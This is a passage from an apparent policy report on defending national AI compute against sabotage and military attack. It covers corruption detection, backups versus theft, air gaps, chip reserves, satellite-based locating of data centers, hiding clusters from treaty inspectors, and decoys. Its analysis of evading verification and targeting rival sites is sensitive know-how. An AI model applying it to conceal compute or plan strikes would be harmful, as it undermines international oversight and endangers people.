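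Corruption also appeals to attackers because it can stay hidden. In *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China at first prefer covert sabotage because a lasting bug can hurt the other side for weeks or months. This is a forecast about a fictional race, but the reasoning fits Fast16.

The best defense is to catch the corruption early. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tested a method that flags suspicious updates and recalculates the latest step. The method limited the damage from hardware faults in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. To guard against sabotage, operators should recalculate steps at another site, on different hardware and with separately maintained software, so that the same fault doesn't corrupt both results. Repeating a random 1% of the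 steps would add about 1% to the run's compute. This would probably catch a fault that affects many steps but could miss one that affects only a few.

### More copies, more chances of theft

Every extra copy of the weights makes total loss less likely and theft more likely. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of destroying any given copy, and a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing it. If these risks are independent, the chance that an attack destroys all n copies is 0.2ⁿ, and the chance that somebody steals at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

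| Copies | Chance that an attack destroys all of them | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 18% |

The percentages are made up, but the pattern is general. The first two or three copies provide most of the protection, and further copies mainly make theft easier. Informal copies are worse because nobody guards them or counts on them in an emergency. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a route to theft.

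Encryption eases the conflict between keeping backups recoverable and keeping them safe from theft, as long as the keys survive. A program can split a key among five people in different cities so that any three can unlock the backups. A thief would then need to compromise three people, and an attacker would have to destroy three of the five pieces to make the backups useless.

Most of the recent security advice comes from Americans worried about theft. The strictest standard is Security Level 5, or SL5, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the most sensitive weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building. An organization may have several enclaves but may not connect them by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers have to be made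 on encrypted drives.

The draft lets each organization set its own limit. If an organization wanted the theft of 2 terabytes of weights to take at least a year, the link could carry only about half a megabit per second. At that rate, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take seven years to send, so a courier would have to carry the backups. With one courier trip a day, an attack could erase a day or more of training instead of 80 minutes.

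The same limit would make it nearly impossible to train one model across several sites. Sending a single update to a trillion-weight model would take three months, even compressed to 4 bits per number. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may not be feasible under their rules, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. Until that question is settled, a government has to choose between the strictest protection against theft and the ability to keep a training run going after losing a site.

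The draft lists availability as a goal alongside secrecy and integrity, but none of its ten groups of controls covers backups or recovery. Later versions may cover them, since this one includes only measures that take years to prepare and is meant to be used alongside existing government controls.

A trailing power should generally put the survival of its backups ahead of their secrecy, because the leading rival already has better models and would gain little from running stolen ones. Secrecy would matter more for an unreleased model nearly as good as the rival's best, or for a new training technique the rival didn't have. China publishes many of its best weights, and no attacker could destroy every downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But published weights don't include the optimizer state, the training text or most of the code, so a developer still needs its own backups.

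Some protections against theft would make an attack more damaging. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict limits on who knows what and living quarters on site in their highest level of protection. Both make spying harder, but limiting knowledge could make a few people irreplaceable, and housing them on site could put them in danger during an attack.

### Working behind an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. Air-gapping a set of backup drives costs almost nothing, but air-gapping a whole research program changes how people work nearly every day.

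Under the SL5 draft, outside data must be held in a separate area while software screens it for malicious content and people review whatever the software flags. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in secure areas. The stricter levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report also rule out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, and the top level rules out remote work.

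An AI lab can avoid some of these drawbacks by running its own models inside the air-gapped network. The SL5 draft also allows quick experiments, including ones that AI models write and run, in confined systems outside the enclaves. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for a lab's head of security, proposes finding out which websites employees use and replacing them one at a time, for example by downloading Wikipedia.

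Little hard evidence exists on how much time an air gap wastes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who generally agreed that the strictest measures would seriously hurt productivity but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make its isolated design unsuitable for general use.

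The time lost to an air gap probably depends on the kind of work. If approving new code takes two hours, a two-week training run finishes less than 1% later, but a one-hour experiment takes three times as long. It therefore makes sense to air-gap the backups and perhaps the largest training runs, and to leave small experiments on a connected network that holds nothing irreplaceable.

A government can't put off building the rest until a crisis. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, wants labs to be able to switch to full protection within six months, after years of preparation. In a 2024 workshop poll reported by Dean, 15 of 27 participants doubted that even a government making AI security its top defense priority could do it that quickly. IFP, an American think tank, recommends developing the tools in advance without necessarily using them all, which would avoid much of the daily cost.

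Even a strict air gap does little against dishonest employees or chips that someone tampered with before delivery.

### Spare chips and civilian compute

After a large attack, a program with perfect backups may still lack the chips to use them. Replacing chips is slow even for the United States, because factories in Taiwan make and package most of its AI chips (Harris and Harris, *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025). China has less access to those factories, and Huawei can't make up the difference quickly.

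China could keep some AI chips in a hidden warehouse, but it has too few chips, and leaving some idle would slow its research. Suppose it stored 10% of them and an attack destroyed half of the rest. It would have 55% left, compared with 50% if all the chips had been in use. By the square-root estimate, the reserve would raise research speed after the attack from 71% of normal to 74%, but cut it by 5% before the attack. The reserve would make up for the lost research only if rebuilding took at least about a year and a half for every year the chips had sat idle.

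Old chips make a better reserve than new ones. When new chips arrive, an operator could store its oldest ones instead of scrapping them, along with matching servers and power equipment. The old chips would use more electricity for the same work, but that could be acceptable in an emergency. Spare switches and cables are also worth buying, since they cost little compared with the chips.

The largest reserve is the compute that normally serves the public. How much research speed it can restore depends on how well the surviving clusters work together. Chips at different companies may need different software, and clusters built to answer users' questions may lack the fast networks that training needs.

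Most of the preparation is legal and organizational. The government would need contracts or emergency powers, a list of which services to cut first, and engineers who know each cluster. It could test the arrangement by borrowing one cluster for a weekend and restoring a real checkpoint on it. Hospitals, banks and payment systems would need guaranteed capacity, because people quickly feel the loss of online services, as Russians did with Yandex's. Civilian data centers with a planned role in the AI program would also become more attractive targets, so the government would have to protect them or expect to lose some too.

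## Keeping the location of computing clusters secret

Secrecy could in principle replace much of the physical hardening a cluster would otherwise need, because a rival can't bomb what it can't find. But large clusters are hard to hide. Builders have to order equipment, clear land, connect power lines and get rid of heat, and each step leaves traces that outsiders can look for. Epoch AI already tracks 99 AI data centers using permits and commercially available satellite images. A superpower with its own satellites, hackers and informants can presumably find more.

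### Signatures from the first order to the first training run

The table shows how well outsiders can see each stage of a large site in China. The ratings are rough judgments, and most would be lower for a small site.

| Stage | Signatures | Public analysts | A leading rival's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment orders | Purchases of chips, transformers and cooling units | Poor | Good for legal imports, weaker for Chinese or smuggled equipment |
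| Land and permits | Land deals, planning documents, ceremonies | Patchy | Fair |
| Construction | Cleared land, foundations, cranes | Good once they know where to look | Very good |
| Power connection | Substations, power lines, generators | Good | Very good |
| Operation | Spinning fans, water vapor, heat | Fair | Good |
| Staff and traffic | Parked cars, deliveries, gossip | Poor | Depends on informants |

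Orders for equipment can reveal a computing cluster before there is anything to photograph. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments watch customs data for unusual imports of AI chips and have banks flag large purchases of specialized hardware. This monitoring works best on goods that cross a border. A Chinese site with Huawei chips and Chinese electrical transformers would leave far fewer records that a foreign government could obtain.

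Permits are most useful in the United States, where backup diesel generators usually need an air quality permit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these permits often give the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints. Many other countries publish less, but Chinese officials publicize some projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that builders began clearing land for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, after an official ceremony in October 2023. In September 2026, the local government announced that another building there had passed a completion step. A secret project would have no public ceremony or announcement, but planners, builders and the electricity company would still know about it.

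The first building at Horinger started running about 20 months after land clearing began, so a rival would have had well over a year to notice the site. Construction also involves many people. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that thousands of workers from several companies are hard to vet. It calls the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project misleading, because a giant data center is much harder to keep secret.

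Satellite images of a half-built site can show details that the roof will later hide, such as where the rows of racks will stand. They can also show that the builder's claims about progress are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, the company building it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems not to have been nearly complete until around August. A government would therefore have trouble using press releases to mislead a rival about a site's progress.

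Substations give a rough idea of a site's size. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility labeled two substations on a satellite image with their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. When a third substation appeared, about as big as the larger one, the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. Chinese utilities are unlikely to publish such information, but a foreign government could use espionage to obtain grid data and look for unexplained demand.

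Once a site is running, the changes visible from above are smaller. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers and colored smudges on the spinning fans, which appear because many satellites photograph each color at a slightly different moment. Heat can also indicate that a site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can show details 3.5 meters across, which is probably enough to pick out warm buildings and equipment.

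### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

The cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's power, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how a cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

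IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

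One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by the industry's standard conversion is

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the computers could use about 191 megawatts and the whole building about 230.

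Few estimates will be this close, because real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. So far, the model's results have been between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch AI could find, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. For Horinger, which it estimates at 170 megawatts, that means a range of roughly 120 to 240 megawatts.

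Misidentified equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and estimated its power capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

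An attacker could tolerate most of these errors. To choose which sites to hit, it mainly needs to know which are the largest.

### How much of China's compute the public can locate

Public knowledge of AI data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By mid-September 2026 it covered 44%, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a wide 90% range of 30 to 79%.

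Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Public counts may therefore include few giant Chinese sites partly because open sources miss them. One of the three, Horinger, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of the roughly 2 million that China had at the end of 2025. Unless the other two sites are enormous, the public database leaves out most of China's AI compute.

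Many of the missing sites may be too small or too poorly documented for Epoch AI's methods, so their absence doesn't show that they are secret. Epoch AI finds many sites through news and company announcements, and it acknowledges that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. The Federation of American Scientists thinks ordinary satellite images are much better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one.

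Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost at least $144 million. Free images from European satellites show cleared land but not individual fans. The American government has its own satellites, so it doesn't need to pay by the square kilometer, and it can also buy commercial research. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a paid product from the research company SemiAnalysis that tracks 5,000 facilities around the world.

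### Small clusters, informants and chip records

Researchers who work on verifying AI treaties have studied hidden clusters, because a country that signed a treaty might cheat by building one. A government looking for clusters to sabotage has much the same problem finding them, but it cannot send inspectors.

Keeping clusters secret makes it much harder to verify an international agreement on AI, because inspectors need to know where the clusters are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips right away, while most other methods need years of development.

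*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. Three are technical and still have unsolved problems: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The paper calls whistleblower programs "implementation-ready" and notes that interviews and intelligence work have precedents, but it is unclear how effective any of the three would be against a determined state. Satellite images are a less robust supplement to the six approaches.

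Small clusters are the hardest to find in images. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000 AI chips in one place. That many Nvidia GB200 chips would need about 10 megawatts, less than half the average for a Chinese data center, so the building might not stand out. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips in total, enough for a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, that splitting a run this way might cost 30% more, which a determined government could afford. The formula based on Epoch AI's reading of the DiLoCo experiments gives a higher figure of 79% more compute for 20 sites, though Google's newer results suggest a much smaller loss.

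Informants can expose a cluster of any size. Suppose each person who knows about a site independently has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of n people reveals it that year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20, running one small site | 2% | 10% |
| 400, running 20 small sites | 33% | 86% |
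| 500, running one giant site | 39% | 92% |
| 3,000, building a giant site | 95% | Almost certain |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, and a large reward could raise it. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the American bank Merrill Lynch, according to Wasil and colleagues. Small sites still have an advantage, because a technician at one of 20 equal sites can reveal the location of only 5% of the chips. But someone at headquarters has to know where all 20 are, so one informant there, or one hacked maintenance database, could expose them all.

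Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on AI chips rather than the buildings that house them, because few companies make the chips and a hidden data center is of little use without them. Chip records also show how much compute has not been located. Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the compute at known sites with total chip sales. If a rival knew that China had 2 million H100-equivalents and had located 1.2 million, it would know to keep looking for the other 800,000.

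Smuggling makes even China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI's high estimate for smuggled chips is more than five times its low one. ChinaTalk argues that the American government can't know how China is using its compute unless it requires chip sellers to identify their customers or adopts a similar rule. China could also increasingly rely on its own chips, for which American companies have no sales records.

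### Hiding a cluster under the sea

The sea could cool a cluster and hide it. The Chinese company Highlander already runs small commercial data centers in steel capsules off the coast of Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips.

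Powering and cooling the cluster on the seabed would be manageable. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, far less than existing undersea cables carry. The chips would fit in 75 to 100 sealed 2-megawatt pods, which would cover about 2 to 9 hectares. No one has independently confirmed a working pod with that much power, so even the pods would be new.

Maintenance is a much bigger obstacle. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and less than 1% failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. But nobody could repair the ones that did fail, and these servers had no AI chips and didn't need the dense network that a large training run depends on. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 chips and was interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Software can deal with many of these interruptions,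 but some network faults require a technician to unplug, clean or replace a part. A state could install large numbers of spare parts and connections in advance, but this would take a lot of money and time.

If the cluster did run, its heat would be hard to see from space. Teague and colleagues expect it to warm the surface of most open coastal waters by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but at that range they would generally be inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make a similar hum, so detecting it would be weak evidence of a cluster.

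The construction would be easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables this large. The few shipyards able to build the pressure hulls are also well known. Later repairs would bring ships back to the same place.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely put its cluster underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed. Such sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but they are much easier to build discreetly and repair. Undersea equipment is also exposed to sabotage, and it can be hard to establish who attacked it, as the 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed.

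### Iran's video of Stargate UAE

On April 3, 2026, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. According to The Next Web (2026), the video began with a blurred satellite view of the desert, then switched to sharp night-vision footage of the site. On-screen text read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

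The video also included a map of the supposed location, which wasn't public at the time. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, which published it in a story carried by The Straits Times. So an enemy knew the location before the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating, and everyone else learned it a few months later.

Neither report explains how Iran found the site. It may have used commercial satellite images, an informant or both. The project would have been hard to keep secret because of its size and its several large American partners. Blurring online maps could hide it only from people who had no other source. If Iran could find Stargate UAE, the United States would probably have little trouble finding a gigawatt site in China.

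The exposure is also permanent, because a company can't move a half-built data center. Fordow stayed in the same mountain for more than 15 years after its discovery. Any plan that relies on secrecy therefore needs another form of protection, such as concrete, spare equipment or a second site.

### What secrecy costs

A secret project can use only builders and suppliers that the government trusts, so it is likely to be slower and more expensive. If vetted companies charged 20% more, a gigawatt of Chinese data center buildings would cost $7.2 billion instead of $6 billion. Secret contracts are also harder to audit. Ukraine's reconstruction agency reportedly overpaid for its transformer shelters even though parliament could investigate the program.

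If a site took three years to build instead of two, China could run its chips in its many other data centers during the extra year, but a rival may already know about those buildings.

Many small sites cost more to run than one large one. Splitting a gigawatt into 10-megawatt clusters would require 100 sites. If each had 20 technicians, they would employ 2,000 people, four times as many as Fairwater 1. Each site would also need its own spare parts, and outside specialists would have to pass a security check before visiting, whereas an open site can call in the manufacturer the same day.

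Secrecy would also be hard on the staff. People who can't say where they work have trouble publishing, attending conferences or changing jobs, and the best engineers have other offers. Researchers in Beijing could use a hidden cluster without knowing its address, but they would struggle to solve hardware problems if they couldn't talk freely with the technicians. A program that cut its outside connections to protect its location would also have all the delays of an air gap.

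Hiding what a site does is cheaper than hiding the site itself. Satellite images don't show who is using the chips inside a building, and Epoch AI says deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret even in the United States. China has more than 1,000 data centers, so a rival with a complete list of addresses would still have to work out which few dozen matter most. Large cooling upgrades would help it narrow the list, and informants could narrow it further. False targets could make the choice harder. However, too much secrecy might keep a rival from learning that an attack would fail.

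Complete secrecy is more realistic for things that use little or no power. Offline checkpoints, encryption keys and spare electrical transformers don't need a new substation or a row of cooling towers, and only a few people have to know where they are. A government could hide these well while assuming that its rival will eventually find every large cluster.

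## Decoys, from Kosovo to Ukraine

A rival that can find every large cluster may still struggle to tell which ones are worth bombing. Decoys are false targets that look real. They can draw weapons away from real targets, delay an attacker while it checks what it is seeing, and leave it unsure what it has destroyed. Finabel, a European organization that promotes cooperation between armies, lists decoys, concealment and camouflage as the main ways to keep an enemy from identifying troops (Finabel, 2025).

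Armies have long used decoys on a large scale. British engineers built 8,400 dummy vehicles and other devices for one operation in 1942, according to War on the Rocks. But most of the evidence on decoys concerns tanks, launchers and aircraft, which an enemy often sees only briefly. A data center stays in one place for years, so a fake one would have to withstand much closer inspection.

### How decoys reduce losses

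Suppose a country has R real sites and D decoys, and an attacker who can't tell them apart destroys W of them, chosen at random. The expected number of real sites lost is

W × R ÷ (R + D).

With 24 real sites and no decoys, an attacker who can destroy six sites destroys six real ones. Adding 24 perfect decoys cuts the expected loss to 6 × 24 ÷ 48 = 3 real sites. Decoys that the attacker recognizes do not reduce the expected loss, as the table shows.

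| Share of decoys the attacker recognizes | Real sites lost with 24 decoys | Real sites lost with 48 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Half | 4 | 3 |
| Three quarters | 4.8 | 4 |
| All | 6 | 6 |

An attacker with 48 weapons to spare could hit all 48 apparent sites and destroy every real one. Decoys therefore work best against scarce weapons, such as the large penetrating bombs the United States used on Fordow.

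Even perfect decoys save no more compute on average than real dispersal. If the country split the same chips equally among 48 real sites, six strikes would destroy an eighth of its compute, the same average share as with 24 real sites and 24 decoys. Dispersal would also work even if the rival knew what was in each building. But decoys let the country keep its 24 real clusters twice as large, which makes it easier to train big models.

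### Disputed tank counts in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army out of Kosovo. The Serbs made fake tanks by mounting black logs on old truck wheels, according to The Independent. They also protected an important bridge by building a fake one out of plastic sheeting 300 meters away, which NATO attacked many times. The materials were cheap, but *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* notes that this kind of deception depended on decades of preparation.

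The two sides, and later the press, gave very different figures for the equipment NATO had hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares these figures.

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
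| Serbian commander, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

*Newsweek* took its figures from a draft report by a NATO team that had searched Kosovo for wrecks. The Independent's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* reported that the draft listed 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed".

The counts differ mainly because they measured different things. The team arrived in July, four weeks to three months after the strikes, and recorded only what was still there. It found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000). For its September count, NATO started with 1,955 pilot reports and accepted a strike if at least one other source, such as cockpit video or a satellite image, supported it. A video can show a bomb hitting a tank, but not whether the army later towed the tank away and repaired it.

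*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes on other evidence. They attributed 19 reports to double counting and 9 to decoys, and could not confirm the other 60.

Across all types of vehicles and guns, NATO identified 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, or about 2%. That is a minimum, because NATO would have counted a decoy as real if it fooled both the pilot and the analysts. The Independent says the fake tanks took many more hits than the real ones, which could fit NATO's figures only if investigators missed most of the decoys.

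None of these sources is neutral. An association that supports the US Air Force publishes *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, and *True Blue* is by a writer who had worked as an Air Force consultant on the campaign. The Serbian commander also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes.

*How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) reports that NATO officers counted 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the withdrawal. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, thought there had been about 350 there, so at most 100 or so could have been out of action. In its yearly arms control declarations, Yugoslavia reported only nine fewer battle tanks in 2000 than in 1999. The declarations may be false, but NATO probably hit many more tanks than it permanently destroyed. It is unclear how many of the hits were on decoys.

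Conditions in Kosovo also favored deception. Many pilots stayed at around 15,000 feet to avoid ground fire, clouds often hid the ground, and the army kept moving its vehicles. The plastic bridge is the closest case to a decoy data center, because the real bridge, like a real data center, couldn't move. But a bridge doesn't use electricity or give off heat, so the fake only had to look right from above.

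### Wooden launchers and painted jets

Ukraine began building wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, soon after the real ones arrived in 2022. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to warships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. An American diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Russia often exaggerates its successes, so decoys may explain only part of the difference.

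The Ukrainian steelmaker Metinvest had supplied more than 250 decoys by September 2023, according to The Irish Times (2023). A fake howitzer took four days to two weeks to build, and a complicated fake radar took up to a month. Workers added metal to some of the howitzers so that, when heated, they would look like recently fired guns on thermal cameras. If the Russians left a decoy alone for too long, the company changed the design.

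The decoys cost far less than the equipment they imitated or the weapons Russia used against them. Metinvest's copy of the American M777 howitzer cost about $1,000, compared with around $4 million for a real one, according to Kyiv Post. A manager told The Irish Times that Russia had fired Kh-35 missiles worth about €1 million at a $1,000 fake radar.

Estimates of how many decoys Russia hit are less certain. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the number at roughly half of Metinvest's output, or about 125 if the company had delivered 250. *True to life but without the price tag* reports the company's boast that Russia had targeted hundreds. Metinvest likes to advertise its success, but the decoys are so cheap that they would be worth making even if cruise missiles hit only one in a hundred.

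Russia has been less careful with some of its own decoys. It painted fighter jets on the concrete at Kirovskoe airfield in Crimea and at least 12 other bases, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) describes how helicopters then parked on the paintings. Russia also painted the outline of a submarine next to a real one, as a satellite image in Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* shows.

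The War Zone points out that a few sharp commercial satellite images are enough to tell a painting from an aircraft, and radar satellites make the difference clearer. Russia may have accepted this limitation because the paintings were a cheap precaution. Africk notes in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine* that fake bombers appeared at two bases that Ukrainian drones had already attacked.

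Russia also buys inflatable aircraft, tanks and launchers, some of them from China. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. The Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, and inflatable hangars that appear to have something warm inside. These are a seller's claims. Even if a hangar can fool a passing drone, it might not fool a satellite that returns every day for a year.

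Attackers use decoys too. In October 2026, a member of a Russian air defense crew said Ukraine was sending more drones without warheads to make the Russians waste ammunition, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru. This is only one soldier's account, but the tactic would be a serious problem for a data center with a few dozen interceptors. Walls and nets would still work after the interceptors ran out.

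### Deception under constant surveillance

Drones now watch the front in Ukraine almost continuously, which has made decoys more useful. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Militarnyi, says large equipment has become so hard to hide that armies depend more on false targets. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported that a Russian strike had recently destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16.

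Frequent surveillance doesn't always provide good pictures. Two American air defense officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, explain that jamming and the risk of losing expensive drones push both sides toward cheaper ones with low-resolution video. A Patriot battery made of painted wood and broken parts can look real from the air. Its crew moves the fake launchers, and after a strike may send a tow truck to make the loss look genuine.

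By the end of 2025, Russia had claimed to have destroyed up to ten Patriot systems, but Ukraine had received only seven by that October and was still using them. The officers attribute the discrepancy to decoys. They also think medium-quality decoys would help against an enemy with better sensors than Russia's, because jamming and a shortage of analysts would still slow it down.

Decoys can also draw attention away from a real target nearby. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reports that Russian troops leave dummy launchers in plain view and hide the real ones close by. After an attack, Ukrainian drone operators look for the launcher and may stop searching when they find the dummy. Russian troops have also set up mannequins at false firing positions to distract drones that recognize targets by machine vision, according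 to UNN.

These tricks work because the attacker has to decide quickly, often from a poor image, before a target moves. A leading rival choosing which data centers to bomb would have months or years to compare satellite images from different seasons, ask informants, and wait for better evidence.

### Four kinds of decoy data center

Battlefield decoys are only a rough guide to fake data centers, so the estimates here are inferences. For a 42-megawatt Chinese site, one of 24 that together make up a gigawatt, the buildings would cost about $250 million and Nvidia racks about $590 million, by ChinaTalk's figures. The table uses three assumptions: an empty shell costs a fifth as much as a finished building, a shell with working power and cooling equipment costs three fifths as much, and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

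| Decoy for a 42-megawatt site | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | $50 million | Uses no power and gives off no heat |
| Empty shell that turns electricity into heat | $150 million, plus $22 million a year | Few deliveries and little for the staff to do |
| Existing data center with ordinary computers | Nothing, or up to $85 million for new outdoor cooling | A strike harms workers and customers |
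| Second genuine hall, with chips moving between the two | $250 million, plus $10 million per move | Trucks, lost time and broken equipment |

An empty shell might fool someone with a single satellite image. But to make the site look right, the builders would have to clear land and install a substation and cooling units, and a rival would then expect it to start running. The shell could pass for a late project for a while, since real data centers also fall behind schedule, but if it gave off no heat for a year, the rival would probably lose interest.

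A shell that used power and produced heat would be much more convincing, but 24 of them would use a gigawatt of electricity. They would cost $3.6 billion to build and $530 million a year to run. If the rival destroyed six sites at random, the decoys would save three real ones, together worth about $2.5 billion, so they would cost more than they saved even if an attack were certain.

Twenty-four cold shells would cost just $1.2 billion, but they would break even only if they fooled the rival completely and the chance of an attack were about 50%. These calculations undervalue the chips, because China can't easily buy replacements at any price. Even so, they suggest that China would usually do better to spend the money on real sites.

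A real data center that does ordinary work is a much better decoy. It has customers, deliveries and a normal electricity bill, and most of its staff need not know it is a decoy. China already has plenty of these. If the government installed the same outdoor cooling at sites with and without AI chips, satellite images would reveal less about which sites held the chips. The new cooling would also prepare ordinary sites to receive AI chips if other sites were destroyed.

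But a successful decoy attracts bombs. An attack on an ordinary data center could kill its staff and cut off banks or hospitals, as the strikes on Yandex cut off payments and taxis. A government would have to decide whether protecting AI chips was worth that risk.

Moving chips among real halls could confuse a rival that had already identified the right building. A 42-megawatt site has about 226 Nvidia racks. At 20 racks a day, removing them would take 11 days and installing them another 11, so a move might take a month with transport and testing. Losing a month of use would waste about $10 million of the chips' value, assuming they last five years. If every site moved its chips once a year, the country would lose about 8% of its compute, which would slow its research by roughly 4% under the square-root estimate.

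The rival might also notice the move, because trucks would leave one hall and arrive at another, and power use would fall at the first and rise at the second. The chips would be offline during the move, and even Yandex's much smaller supercomputers were out of action for at least two weeks when the company moved them. It therefore makes more sense to choose a hall for new chips when they arrive than to keep moving chips that already work.

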